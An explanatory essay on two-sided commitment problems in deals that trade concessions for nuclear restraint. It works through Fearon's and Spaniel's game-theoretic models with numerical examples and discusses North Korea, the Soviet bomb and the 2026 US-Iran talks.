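# Two-sided commitment problems in trading concessions for nuclear restraint

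## What is traded in a nuclear restraint deal, and why can each side doubt the other?

In a nuclear restraint deal, one state gives another something of value, and in return the other does not build nuclear weapons. Both can stand to gain and still fail to make a deal, because each has to consider what the other will do after getting what it wanted. In November 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what the point of an agreement with the United States would be "if it is violated two months later", the Hindustan Times reported. The broadcaster Al Arabiya, citing one unnamed source, reported that Washington was insisting on written guarantees that Iran would not resume enriching uranium.

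In a nuclear restraint deal, a stronger state (A) offers concessions to a weaker state (B) in return for B not building a nuclear weapon. A can offer anything B values, such as money, fuel, trade, sanctions relief, territory, or a promise about B's security. B offers not to use its option to build, meaning its ability to start or restart a weapons program that would be worth the sacrifices required. The option lapses when those sacrifices become too great, or when an attack would stop the attempt before B had a weapon.

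As long as B can still build nuclear weapons, it can take A's concessions and build them anyway, which is called pocketing. A can also cheat by stopping or reversing the concessions even though B has complied, which is called withdrawal.

### What the option to build consists of

The hard part of building a first nuclear weapon is usually getting the material, and the two main options are enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, mostly in fast-spinning centrifuges. Most power reactors need only a few percent, while weapons designers want about 90 percent. The early stages of enrichment take most of the effort, so uranium at 60 percent needs relatively little further work to reach weapons grade. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons, and a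 reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Breakout time is how long B would need to produce enough material for one weapon after deciding to do so. It excludes the time needed to build a device and fit it to a missile, so B could not necessarily use a weapon that soon.

Much of this equipment has civilian uses, so a state that has never begun a weapons program can still have a valuable option to start one. Some of the equipment gives other states more warning that its owner is moving toward a bomb. Operators of a light water reactor, the most common type for generating electricity, must shut it down to unload the fuel, and satellites can detect the shutdown. *Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence 2020), a study of the 1994 nuclear agreement between the United States and North Korea, describes such a reactor as leaving its owner with a modest ability to make a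 bomb, which it could use only after taking a visible and costly step.

### Why no court can hold the parties to it

Political scientists call the difficulty a commitment problem. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, defined it as a situation in which states cannot reach a bargain they would all prefer because at least one would have "an incentive to renege on the terms". The buyer and seller of a house face a similar temptation, but the law mostly removes it because whoever breaks the contract can expect to pay. States have no authority above them to enforce their agreements, a condition that theorists of international politics call anarchy. The International Court of Justice can rule on a treaty, but enforcing the ruling falls to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency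 can report a breach but cannot stop it. Any remedy might also come too late to be useful, since B might already own a bomb by the time of a judgment.

Fearon, however, thought the usual argument from anarchy was not enough to explain war. Even if nobody prevents states from fighting, war causes losses that a settlement would avoid, so some settlement should leave both sides better off. Suppose the disputed thing is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning it by force, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each then expects 40 from war (half of 100, minus the loss of 10), so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40.

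Now suppose that surprise helps, so that whoever strikes first has a 65 percent chance of winning. Each side can then expect 55 from attacking an opponent who is keeping the peace. For neither to attack, each would need at least 55 from a deal, or 110 in total, but there is only 100 to share. Both sides still prefer some splits to open war, but under any split at least one side would gain from a surprise attack. These numbers are only illustrative, but they follow Fearon's rule that no split holds once striking first rather than second raises the chance of victory by more (30 points here) than the combined costs of fighting (20 here).

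He compares the two states to gunslingers without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Many traders stay honest because they expect to deal with each other again, but this cannot restrain the gunslingers, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. Cheating in a nuclear deal is usually less final. A can survive losing a fuel shipment and B can survive a late one, so the threat to stop cooperating can deter some cheating. That threat is much weaker after B has a weapon, or after B has destroyed the plants that gave it leverage.

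Fearon doubted that pure first-strike cases were common and gave more weight to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it fears a stronger rival later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind both, a large and rapid shift in power that makes the current terms unattractive to whichever side will be stronger later. He also found it in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where the side that gains the territory is in a stronger position in the next dispute. B's nuclear plants, which are both A's reason for negotiating and what it wants B to trade away, also affect future bargaining power.

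### Where each side is exposed

A deal takes time to carry out, and the risks move as it proceeds.

| Stage | What happens | A's exposure | B's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | The two sides settle terms; nothing has changed hands | B can go on working while the talks last | A can drag out the talks and keep its sanctions |
| First delivery | A sends fuel or money, or lifts some sanctions | B can keep what has arrived and build anyway | Slight |
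| First restraint | B stops its plants and admits inspectors | B can expel the inspectors and restart | B loses working time, and A learns more about the plants |
| Dismantlement | B destroys plants or ships material abroad | B may have a second, secret plant | B parts with its leverage over A |
| The years after | A keeps delivering; B keeps from building | B can rebuild if it can bear the cost | A can stop delivering, demand more, or attack |

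Negotiators can reverse the order of the first delivery and the first restraint, or break both into small steps, and whoever moves first carries more of the early risk. Changing the order helps less with the last two stages. Lawrence argues that a change in incentives, which both sides can foresee, blocks the bargain. North Korea's ability to produce plutonium was the main reason the United States was dealing with it and, in Lawrence's account, its only bargaining chip. If North Korea had irreversibly given up this ability in exchange for written promises of normal relations, it could not have expected the United States to keep them.

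### Concessions that continue and restraint that lasts

Much of the risk to each side depends on whether A can withdraw its concessions. Fuel shipments and trade licences are continuing concessions, which B receives month by month and A can end at the first sign of a weapons program. The political scientist William Spaniel calls a deal that trades continuing concessions for continuing restraint a butter-for-bombs agreement. Cash, territory and technology are one-off concessions, which A cannot easily recover after handing them over. Continuing concessions give A some protection against B pocketing them and building weapons anyway, because B would lose future benefits, but B faces the risk that A will withdraw them for as long as the deal runs. With a one-off concession, B keeps its reward whatever A does next, but A has less to withhold if B restarts its program.

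Many concessions are harder to classify. Lifting sanctions may seem like a single act, but how easily A can undo it depends on its legal form. For example, AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) cites US officials as saying that the US-Iran memorandum of June 2026 would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. A gives up little when it makes a security promise, but perhaps a great deal when B calls on it.

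Reactors are the most instructive example of a mixed concession. Under the 1994 agreement, North Korea was to dismantle its plutonium reactors, and a US-led consortium was to build it light water reactors. Both sides knew that fossil-fuel power stations would have been quicker and cheaper to build and easier to connect to the country's grid. North Korea still asked for light water reactors, although it could not fuel or run them without continual outside help. This is an odd choice if the reactors were simply a reward.

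Lawrence argues that the dependence was the attraction. Construction makes up around 70 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so the builder spends most of the money before the plant produces anything. Lawrence applies a distinction from Fearon's later work between sunk costs and tied hands. The construction spending is a sunk cost, which shows seriousness because a state with no intention of staying would not want to incur it. The builder then needs decades of operation to get a return, which ties its hands by making it costlier to walk away later. B is also bound, because few states can enrich uranium on an industrial scale and the suppliers could cut off the fuel if B began extracting plutonium.

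This reading of the Korean talks is contested. Lawrence supports it with declassified documents and interviews with US officials. The more familiar accounts treat the reactors as payment and disagree over whether North Korea meant to cheat from the start or the United States delivered too slowly. The reactors would work the same way whichever account of the motives is right. A concession can change what each side stands to lose ten years later, and its cash value is a poor guide to that change.

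B's restraint varies in a similar way. B can reverse a freeze by switching its centrifuges back on. Diluting enriched uranium is harder to reverse, since B needs centrifuges and time to enrich it again. Destroying the plant is the least reversible step. Lawrence calls a physical process irreversible when nobody can undo it without spending additional energy and resources, which makes irreversibility a matter of cost. B's engineers still remember how they built the first plant, so dismantlement only raises the rebuild cost, the amount B must spend to get the weapon after it has complied. B loses that option only if the amount becomes prohibitive or an attack would cut the attempt short.

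Each side's risk depends more on how the concessions are paired than on either concession alone. If B freezes its program in exchange for monthly fuel, each side can stop when the other does, and neither has lost much. If B destroys its plants in exchange for the same fuel, A can stop deliveries and B cannot quickly respond. A large cash payment for a freeze puts A in the weak position. Exchanging a one-off payment for destroyed plants on the same day would not solve the problem, because dismantlement is slow and A cannot deliver some of what B most wants, such as not being attacked, in a single day.

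### Why agreement on the price is not enough

Restraint deals also fail for reasons other than commitment problems. B may value a weapon more than the most A would concede for it, leaving no bargain to enforce. Or a bargain may exist, but the two sides miss it because A does not know the least B would accept and B has an incentive to exaggerate that minimum. Powell explains that, under this uncertainty, a larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for the state making it, so the best offer usually carries some risk of refusal. Better information should make missed bargains less likely.

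Better information need not ease a commitment problem. In Fearon's treatment, the states hide nothing from each other and their motives never change. They still can't rely on the deal, because each can work out exactly when the other would gain by breaking it. Neither Fearon nor Powell concludes that secrecy is harmless. Fearon expects hidden motives to make commitment problems worse, and Powell sets uncertainty aside as a method, to look at what else can go wrong. Powell's reason is partly historical. Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939, which made it less willing to accommodate him.

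Inspection can help establish whether B is complying now, but not whether either side will keep the deal later. Inspectors can tell A whether B's known plants are idle and, with luck, find undeclared ones. They cannot tell A whether B will restart its plants in five years, because that depends on B's interests at that time. A perfect inspection record also cannot assure B that A will still think the fuel worth sending once B has nothing left to restart. A may even take such a record as a sign that it can stop sending fuel.

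Lawrence argues that the terms were never the main obstacle in the Korean case. By 1992, North and South Korea had set out what denuclearization would involve, and US officials were already signaling that normal relations could follow. North Korean negotiators took hard positions on inspections and US troops, but they often dropped them when Washington gave ground elsewhere, which suggests to Lawrence that these positions were bargaining tactics. Analysts who think the regime was only playing for time would say that it would not have accepted any offer, in which case the failure was not a commitment problem in Fearon's sense. A dispute over terms and a commitment problem are hard to tell apart from outside, since in both the talks drag on and each government accuses the other of bad faith, but they call for different remedies. A larger offer might win over a state that is holding out for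 more. It does little for a state that likes the terms but expects the other side to break them, unless it also changes what the other side would gain by doing so.

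## What stops the weaker state from taking the concessions and building anyway?

In Spaniel's model, deals that trade concessions for nuclear restraint can work, partly because the weaker state can do at least as well by collecting concessions indefinitely as by taking one and then building. Spaniel had originally set out to show that power politics would doom such deals. In the acknowledgments to *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), he recalls seeing Barack Obama on television in 2009, urging Iran to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear program. Theories of international politics suggested to him that strong states have no reason to negotiate with states that lack power, so the offer was a ploy Iran would never fall for.

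### The order of moves

A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and there is no final period. The prize stands for whatever they dispute apart from the bomb itself, such as territory, trade or money. In a simplified version of the game that Spaniel sets out in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019), a chapter of the same book, each period runs as follows:

1. A offers B a share of the prize, x.
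2. B accepts the share or goes to war over the prize.
3. If B has accepted, it decides whether to spend k on building the weapon.
4. A sees whether B is building and can attack before B finishes. If A holds back, B has the weapon from the next period on.

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic and describe no real country:

- p = 0.3 is B's chance of winning a war without the weapon.
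- p′ = 0.6 is B's chance of winning a war with it.
- cB = 0.1 is what a war costs B per period, and cA = 0.2 is what it costs A.
- k = 1 is the cost of building, equal to one period's whole prize.
- δ = 0.9 is the weight each side puts on the next period, so that 1 received next period is worth 0.9 today.

War is final in this version, and the winner takes the prize in every period afterwards. An unarmed B can expect p − cB = 0.2 per period from fighting, and an armed B can expect p′ − cB = 0.5. A makes the offers and has no reason to give B more than it could get by fighting, so B receives 0.2 when it has no weapon and no believable threat to build one, and 0.5 once it is armed. With δ = 0.9, a share received every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10 times one period's share.

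### When A can pay nothing for restraint

Suppose A concedes only 0.2 and B starts to build. If A lets B finish, A keeps 0.8 in this period and 0.5 in each later one, which is worth 0.8 + 4.5 = 5.3 today. If A attacks, it fights an unarmed B and expects 1 − p − cA in every period. If war cost A only 0.1 per period, attacking would be worth 6, so A would attack. Anticipating this, B would not build, because it would spend k and still get only 0.2 per period, and A would not need to offer more. But with cA at 0.2, as in the rest of the example, attacking is worth only 5. A would rather let B arm, so its threat to attack is not credible.

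A can also offer nothing if building is too expensive for B. The weapon would raise B's share by 0.3 in every period after this one, a gain worth 2.7 today. If the cost of building, k, were above 2.7, B would stay unarmed without any reward or threat. At k = 1, building leaves B 1.7 better off than accepting a share of 0.2 indefinitely.

A must therefore consider offering concessions when B would gain by building and A would not use force to stop it. B loses this leverage if the weapon would be too useful or not useful enough. If p′ were 0.65, A would expect 4.85 from tolerating the weapon and 5 from attacking, so it would attack, and B's threat to build would win no concessions. If p′ were 0.4, B would gain only 0.9 from a weapon that cost 1 to build, so A could ignore the threat. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a political science blog post, describes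 the same two limits in words. The weapon has to improve B's terms enough for A to take the threat seriously, but not so much that A would rather fight.

### The smallest payment that works

B has two options when A offers it x in every period. It can comply, which gives it x forever:

x/(1 − δ)

Or it can pocket the current payment, spend k, and receive the armed share from the next period on:

x − k + δ(p′ − cB)/(1 − δ)

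B complies if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Subtracting x from both sides leaves δx/(1 − δ) on the left, and multiplying through by (1 − δ)/δ gives the smallest payment that keeps B from building:

x* = (p′ − cB) − k(1 − δ)/δ

In the example, x* = 0.5 − 0.111, or about 0.389. The term k(1 − δ)/δ, here 0.111, is the building cost spread over the periods in which B would have the weapon. Losing 0.111 every period forever, starting next period, is equivalent to losing 1 today. A can therefore offer B its armed share minus this per-period cost.

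The calculation already allows for some cheating, since B's second option includes x. B can always keep one payment and start building the same day. In this model, it cannot also collect the next payment, because by then B is armed and its old arrangement with A has ended.

A must also prefer the deal to letting B build. Under the deal, A keeps about 0.611 per period, worth 6.11 in total, which is more than the 5.3 it gets by conceding 0.2 and letting B build.

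| What happens | Worth to B | Worth to A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 0.2 and B builds | 3.70 | 5.30 | 9.00 |
| A pays 0.389 and B builds anyway | 3.89 | 5.11 | 9.00 |
| A pays 0.389 in every period and B complies | 3.89 | 6.11 | 10.00 |

At exactly 0.389, B is indifferent between complying and building, and a slightly larger payment would tip it toward complying.

The last column shows where the gains from the deal come from. Building a weapon adds nothing to the prize, so the 1 that B uses to build it is lost to both sides. If B does not build, the two sides can share that 1. Compared with conceding 0.2 and letting B build, A gains 0.81 from the deal and B gains 0.19. Spaniel explains the stability of these agreements in the same way. If A withdraws the concessions, B switches to building, and both sides lose the saving they were sharing.

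A would concede up to 0.47 per period before it did better by letting B build, so any concession between 0.389 and 0.47 could support a deal. B gets the bottom of that range only because A sets the terms in the model. Real governments would bargain over the amount. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon models bargaining and enforcement separately and finds that states that care more about the future can enforce an agreement more easily but also have reason to bargain harder and hold out longer. Patience also raises the minimum concession here. At δ = 0.99, x* rises to about 0.49 because the one-time cost of building is small relative to an endless stream of better terms.

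### Why the payments have to continue

A single large payment up front would not stop B from building, whatever its size, because B keeps it either way. The deal gives B 0.189 per period more than the 0.2 it would get without a threat to build, and that extra stream is worth 1.89 today. If A hands over 1.89 at once and then pays 0.2 per period, B's payoff from then on is 2 if it complies and 3.7 if it builds, so it builds. A ends up with 3.41, much worse than if it had offered nothing and let B build.

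The weaker state's compliance depends on the concessions it still expects to receive, however generous past ones were. Small, frequent concessions are therefore better than large, rare ones, because a state that builds anyway keeps only what it has already received.

A also has a reason to keep making concessions. If it cuts the concession to 0.2, it gains 0.189 once, but B then builds and A loses 0.111 in every later period, a loss with a present value of 1. A has this reason only while B can still build. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, the abstract of a talk at Stanford, Spaniel (2016) identifies the loss of that ability as one of two main causes of failed deals.

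It is less certain how much of the historical record the model explains. *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (Spaniel 2019) reports that more than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have done so, and credits agreements with the difference. The count alone cannot establish this, because a state that fears an attack or finds the weapon too expensive also stays unarmed, and in the model it receives nothing for doing so. Duck of Minerva more cautiously describes these deals as an overlooked part of the explanation, without calling them the most important part.

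### What brings pocketing back

If workable deals exist whenever B can credibly threaten to build, it is harder to explain why a state would build a weapon. Spaniel concludes in *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a short Game Theory 101 lesson on the model, that explaining proliferation requires explaining why bargaining failed. The baseline model assumes that A can see B building, that the cost of building stays the same, and that B's government wants the same things throughout. If A offered little because it expected to catch B in time, the ability to build in secret can be enough to make B better off taking the concessions and building anyway. If the weapon becomes cheaper or B's government changes, B gains from doing so only if A fails to adjust its offer.

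#### Hidden building

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) studies a similar game in which the stronger state may not notice that the weaker one is arming. When the stronger state sees the decision to arm perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters any large and rapid shift in power, and peace holds. When the weaker state can arm unseen, it may try to finish a weapon before it is detected, and the stronger state, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

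In their model, an attempt to build sets off a warning with probability ps, and A gets no false alarms. Take the case in which A would attack on receiving a warning. B then gains from building only if it gets through undetected, so the threat alone restrains it if

(1 − ps) × δ(p′ − p)/(1 − δ) ≤ k

In the example, the weapon is worth 2.7 to B if it succeeds and costs 1 to attempt, so A needs at least a 63 percent chance of catching B to deter it from building. Below that level, if A offers nothing extra and an attack is worth its cost to A, neither side can act predictably. If B never built, A would have no reason to attack without a warning, which would make building worth the risk for B. If B always built, A would always attack. Debs and Monteiro find that B builds some of the time and A sometimes attacks without a warning. If A had a 50 percent chance of receiving a warning when B builds,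 it would attack after about 26 percent of periods without one, and some of those attacks would hit a B that had not been building. Better warning makes such wars rarer and reduces the share of them that are mistaken.

A could instead offer B concessions. With a 50 percent chance of a warning and A ready to attack when one comes, concessions worth about 0.237 per period would be enough to stop B from building in this example, because B already runs a considerable risk by building. But making concessions gives A a new reason to attack, since a successful strike would remove the threat and let A stop making them. In Debs and Monteiro's analysis, the deal survives only if A loses less from the concessions than from a war, with the war's losses averaged over the time it keeps B from trying again. They show that this condition can fail even when both sides are very patient.

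Secrecy matters less when A would not have attacked anyway. If A noticed building at once, it could cut that period's concession to 0.2, and a standing offer of 0.37 would be enough to keep B from starting. If A noticed nothing until the weapon was ready, it would need to offer 0.389, which is x* again. Hiding the work spares B the cut for only one period, because building takes one period and A notices the finished weapon.

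Longer projects widen the gap. Suppose building takes five periods and B pays the whole cost at the start. Giving B about 0.28 each period deters it if A would see the work begin and cut B back to 0.2 until the work ended. If B can hide all five periods, A has to give about 0.33. If A gives only 0.28 because it wrongly believes it would notice, B gains by building in secret and collecting the 0.28 for all five periods. A secret second plant, such as the enrichment program that the United States suspected in North Korea, poses this danger. Inspection raises the chance of a warning, and A can also cover some of the remaining risk by giving more.

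#### A falling building cost

Building may get cheaper as B's engineers gain experience or as equipment becomes easier to buy. If k falls from 1 to 0.5, the smallest concession that works rises from 0.389 to 0.444. A can raise its concession to keep the deal and still have 5.56, more than the 5.3 it gets by letting B build. But if the treaty fixes the concession at 0.389, B gets 4.39 by taking it and building, and only 3.89 by complying.

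A is no longer willing to concede more when k falls below 0.27. At k = 0.2, for example, A would have to concede 0.478 per period and would keep only 5.22 in total. It does better by conceding 0.2 and letting B build. B then gets its weapon but receives no special concession.

B can therefore be better off when a weapon costs more to build. At k = 0.2, B builds and gets 4.5. At k = 0.3, a deal becomes possible at 0.467 per period, which is worth 4.67 to B and 5.33 to A, so both gain from the higher cost. Spaniel makes the same point about states considering a weapon in general. According to Duck of Minerva, B has to find the cost bearable but unattractive.

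A's greater difficulty is that it may not know what building would cost B. Suppose A thinks k is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. It can offer 0.444, which satisfies B in either case and leaves A with 5.56. Or it can offer 0.389 and accept an even chance that B will take the concessions and build. The lower offer is worth 6.11 to A if B's cost is high and 5.11 if it is low, an average of 5.61. Because this is slightly more than 5.56, A can knowingly choose the lower offer despite the risk. Powell describes this trade-off between a larger share and a greater risk of refusal. Spaniel gives this kind of uncertainty, about B's ability or its past nuclear work, as the other main reason that states build despite available deals.

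Some concessions change the cost of building. Civilian nuclear help, for example, teaches skills that a weapons program can use. Spaniel (2022), in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, asks why opponents of proliferation would give this help instead of money, which doesn't have that drawback. In his model, assistance shortens the time B needs to get the weapon, but it also gives the donor information about B's technical ability, which helps the donor set its other concessions more accurately. A donor that learns B is closer to a weapon than it had thought can raise its offer before B decides to build.

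#### A new government in B

The simplified game treats B as a single decision-maker with fixed interests. A change of government need not end the deal, because it does not depend on anyone's promise. New leaders who face the same costs and put the same weight on the future as their predecessors will keep complying.

A new government in B may differ from the one before it. If it expects to hold power for a long time, it may put more weight on later periods. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95 for B, the smallest concession it will accept rises from 0.389 to about 0.447. A leader who wants the weapon for prestige, or who came to power by denouncing the deal, may also need a larger concession. A can keep such a government from building if A recognizes the change and still thinks the larger concession is worthwhile. If A keeps offering the old amount, the new government can take the next concession and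 start building.

A new government also inherits any territory or cash that A gave the old one, and keeps it even if it builds. Ongoing payments give the new leaders something to lose from their first day in office, though A may have only one payment period to find out whether that is enough to stop them from building.

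## What stops the stronger state from withdrawing the concessions later?

The stronger state keeps making concessions only while the weaker state could still build nuclear weapons, which is why Spaniel counts the loss of that ability among the main causes of failed deals. In the running example, once B loses that ability, A can cut the concession from 0.389 per period to B's unarmed share of 0.2, a gain of 1.89 in present value.

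B can lose its option to build nuclear weapons because it has dismantled too much or because A has become willing to attack any new attempt. B can refuse to dismantle its plants or demand concessions in return, but it has no such control over A's willingness to fight.

### When rebuilding costs too much

Suppose B has complied and A cuts the concession to 0.2. B faces the same choice as a state that has never built, except that k is now its rebuild cost. It will put up with the cut if

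k ≥ δ(p′ − p)/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is what the weapon would add to B's later shares, or 2.7 in the example.

A can cut the concession even before B's rebuild cost, k, reaches 2.7. At k = 2, the smallest payment that keeps B from building is 0.278, so A can cut the concession to that level. Every 0.1 that B adds to its own rebuild cost lowers the payment by about 0.011 per period, and B's losses, which start next period, are together worth 0.1 today. The rebuild cost can also rise without any demolition, as engineers retire, idle machines corrode and suppliers tighten their export rules, so B may slowly lose its leverage during a long freeze.

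In the basic game, where A sees everything B does, raising k from 1 to 2.7 through dismantlement only transfers 1.7 from B to A, because the two sides share a total of 10 whether B's plants are idle or dismantled. A government in B that understands this will offer to freeze its plants but resist dismantling them, even if it never intends to build. A therefore cannot treat B's reluctance to destroy its plants as proof that B plans to cheat.

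### Why B might still dismantle something

Dismantlement is more useful when A cannot see what B is doing. Suppose A gets no warning before the weapon is finished, and war costs A only 0.1 per period, so that attacking an unarmed B is worth 6 to A. If B's rebuild cost is 0.5, A would have to concede 0.444 to keep B from building. That would leave A with 5.56, so A prefers to attack. B cannot prevent the attack by promising to leave its plants idle, because A cannot check.

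If B visibly destroys enough equipment to raise its rebuild cost to 1, the payment it needs falls to 0.389. A then keeps 6.11 under a deal, slightly more than it expects from attacking, so A pays. The table shows the same calculation for higher rebuild costs.

| B's rebuild cost | Payment needed per period | What happens | Worth to B | Worth to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.444 | No deal; B sometimes builds and A often attacks | 2.00 | 6.00 |
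| 1.0 | 0.389 | Deal | 3.89 | 6.11 |
| 2.0 | 0.278 | Deal | 2.78 | 7.22 |
| 2.7 | 0.200 | A pays nothing for restraint | 2.00 | 8.00 |

B nearly doubles its payoff by destroying some of its equipment, but loses all of that gain if it destroys too much. Its best rebuild cost here is 0.9, the lowest at which A is willing to make concessions and not attack. A also wants B to dismantle equipment, but would prefer that B dismantle more and raise its rebuild cost to 2.7.

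Spaniel considers the same decision in the chapter *You Get What You Give*, which adds a choice about divestment to a game in which A monitors B imperfectly. Spaniel finds that states sometimes benefit from making their own nuclear option costlier. In the example, B benefits from doing so if its rebuild cost was so low that A would not make a deal. If a deal was already working, only A benefits.

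### Giving up leverage in pieces

Giving up plants also weakens B in later talks. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) analyzes the same problem for territory. In each round of the paper's model, one state proposes a division of the land, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The land each side holds after one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next. A state that gives up a province is therefore weaker when the next demand comes, and its rival cannot credibly promise to make no further demands.

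Fearon proves that the weaker side does not fight over the first village if the states can divide the land as finely as they like and the odds of winning change smoothly with the land held. Under those conditions, some demand is always small enough to be worth granting, because the state that grants it enjoys another period of peace on its remaining land. The result is a series of small concessions. These stop at a rough balance between the two states if land has little effect on the odds of winning, but if the effect is large, the smaller state can end up with almost nothing, without a war.

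War becomes possible again when a small transfer causes a jump in strength. Fearon gives the example of land across a mountain range or river, where a foothold may sharply improve a state's chances of winning a war. No intermediate concession is available, and the state that gains the foothold cannot commit to not using it.

The same distinction applies to dismantlement. If B can raise its rebuild cost from 1 to 2.7 in seventeen steps of 0.1, it needs an extra 0.1 from A at each step to be no worse off, and neither side has much at risk at any point. But if B's whole program depends on one reactor, and destroying it would raise the rebuild cost to 2.7 in a day, B would need an extra 1.7 at once, which is more than the entire prize for the period. A would have to promise B the rest later, and once the reactor is gone, A has no reason to keep that promise.

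Even the seventeen small steps bring A no net gain in the basic game, since it gives up 0.1 each time to save 0.1. A therefore needs another reason to want dismantlement, such as less fear of a hidden program. Fearon's result also doesn't establish that B will be satisfied with the final outcome. B may be fairly compensated for each step and still end up with no leverage, dependent on A's restraint for anything it wants afterward.

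### When A becomes willing to attack

In Fearon's territorial game, the concessions themselves shift the balance of power. The balance can also shift for reasons outside the bargain, such as one economy growing faster, and B can then lose its leverage without dismantling anything.

A may become more willing to fight after its army recovers from another war or its intelligence about B's plants improves. In *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, Spaniel (2015) finds that the two sides can reach a deal if A will never be willing to attack. But if A cannot credibly threaten an attack today and B expects that it will be able to later, B faces what Spaniel calls a "window of opportunity", in which it must build now or go without concessions later.

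In the example, suppose war lowers A's payoff by 0.3 per period now and by 0.1 from the next period on, with everything else unchanged. An attack today would be worth only 4 to A. If A lets B build, A gets at least 4.5, even after giving B all of today's prize, so B can build safely today. From the next period on, A would rather attack an unfinished program than let B arm, so B would not build and A would give it only 0.2.

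Call today's payment x. If B builds now, it receives x, spends 1, and has the armed share of 0.5 from the next period on:

x − 1 + 0.9 × 0.5/0.1 = x + 3.5

If B waits, it receives x today and 0.2 in every later period:

x + 0.9 × 0.2/0.1 = x + 1.8

B gains 1.7 by building, whatever the size of today's payment, x. B collects x before it decides and keeps it either way, so x cancels out when B compares building with not building. Even if A handed over the entire prize, B would still build the same day.

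Both sides would still do better if A paid 0.389 in every period and B stayed unarmed. The later payments would persuade B to wait, but A has no reason to make them once its threat becomes credible.

A becomes willing to attack when its war cost falls below 0.17 per period, so the level it falls to matters more than the size of the fall. A fall from 0.18 to 0.16 would destroy the deal, but a larger fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would leave it intact.

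A longer period of weakness does not keep B from building, at least when both sides know when it will end. Suppose A stays unwilling to fight for five periods. In the fifth, B will build no matter what A concedes, so A has no reason to give it more than 0.2. In the fourth, building gives B x + 3.5, where x is what A gives it in that period. Waiting a period and then building gives it only x + 0.9 × (0.2 + 3.5), or x + 3.33, so B builds in the fourth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so B starts immediately.

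B may be unsure whether A will recover its willingness to fight. Suppose B thinks there is some chance that A will be willing to attack from the next period on, and that otherwise A never will be. A deal at the minimum of 0.389 fails however small that chance is, because that payment is only just enough for B to accept the deal. If B has negotiated 0.45 per period, it will accept a risk of up to about 24 percent, again because of the extra it expects to receive later.

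### Did a closing window produce the Soviet bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, argues that exhaustion after the Second World War meant that an American preventive attack was not credible, but that lingering concern about a later attack led Moscow to build the bomb. In terms of the example, Stalin was in B's position while A's war cost was still 0.3.

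The claim that the United States was unlikely to attack in those years is well supported, but exhaustion was only part of the reason. Some Americans did call for a preventive war, and Churchill had his staff plan a surprise attack on Soviet forces for July 1945, which his advisers rejected as infeasible. The American nuclear force was also small. From 1946 until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 American bombers could carry nuclear weapons, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. In 1948, a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. A government with such a force might hesitate to start a war even if its army were rested. These limits weaken exhaustion as the explanation, but they support the idea of a window, since the United States was adding bombs and aircraft each year, which would have made an attack easier over time.

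It is harder to establish whether Moscow saw a window. Soviet ideologists were again arguing in 1945 that war could not be eliminated while capitalism survived, so Soviet leaders had reason to expect conflict with the West at some point. But that belief would justify building a bomb in any year, whether or not the Americans were weary of war. Spaniel's explanation requires Soviet leaders to have thought that they could build one safely at that time and might be unable to later.

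The timing of the program also suggests that Moscow would have built the bomb anyway. Soviet scientists began organized work on it during the war against Germany, before anyone could have known how the Americans would feel when the war ended. Stalin turned this modest effort into a crash program within weeks of Hiroshima. A closing window could explain the hurry and the willingness of a ruined country to put a huge workforce into the project, but so could the fact that its main rival had the weapon and had just used it. If Stalin valued the bomb more than any concession the United States could reasonably offer, no deal was possible and the commitment problem was not the cause.

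The United States never made a serious offer of lasting concessions, which would have been a good test. The closest it came was the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. This objection may have come from a fear that the Americans would keep their advantage after the Soviet Union had accepted inspection, but it is equally possible that the Soviet government had already decided to have its own bomb and wanted to gain time.

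China's nuclear program shows that a state's threat to attack does not automatically return when it recovers from a war. By China's first test in 1964, almost two decades after the Second World War, officials in Washington had considered stopping the program by force and decided against it. The stakes were lower than with the Soviet Union, which may explain the decision, but a Soviet planner in 1946 could not have known whether the United States would attack once it had recovered.

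### What else might hold A to the deal

A may keep making concessions to a state that can no longer build nuclear weapons if it worries about how other governments would react to a withdrawal. In the example, A gains 1.89 by cutting B off and loses 0.81 for each other state in B's position that gives up its own deal and builds in response, so cutting B off would be a mistake only if at least three such states did so. But states that can still build have little reason to react, since A's self-interest will keep it making concessions to them. States that A is asking to dismantle have much more reason to study how it treated B, so A has the most reason to keep its concessions to B when it expects to negotiate more dismantlement deals.

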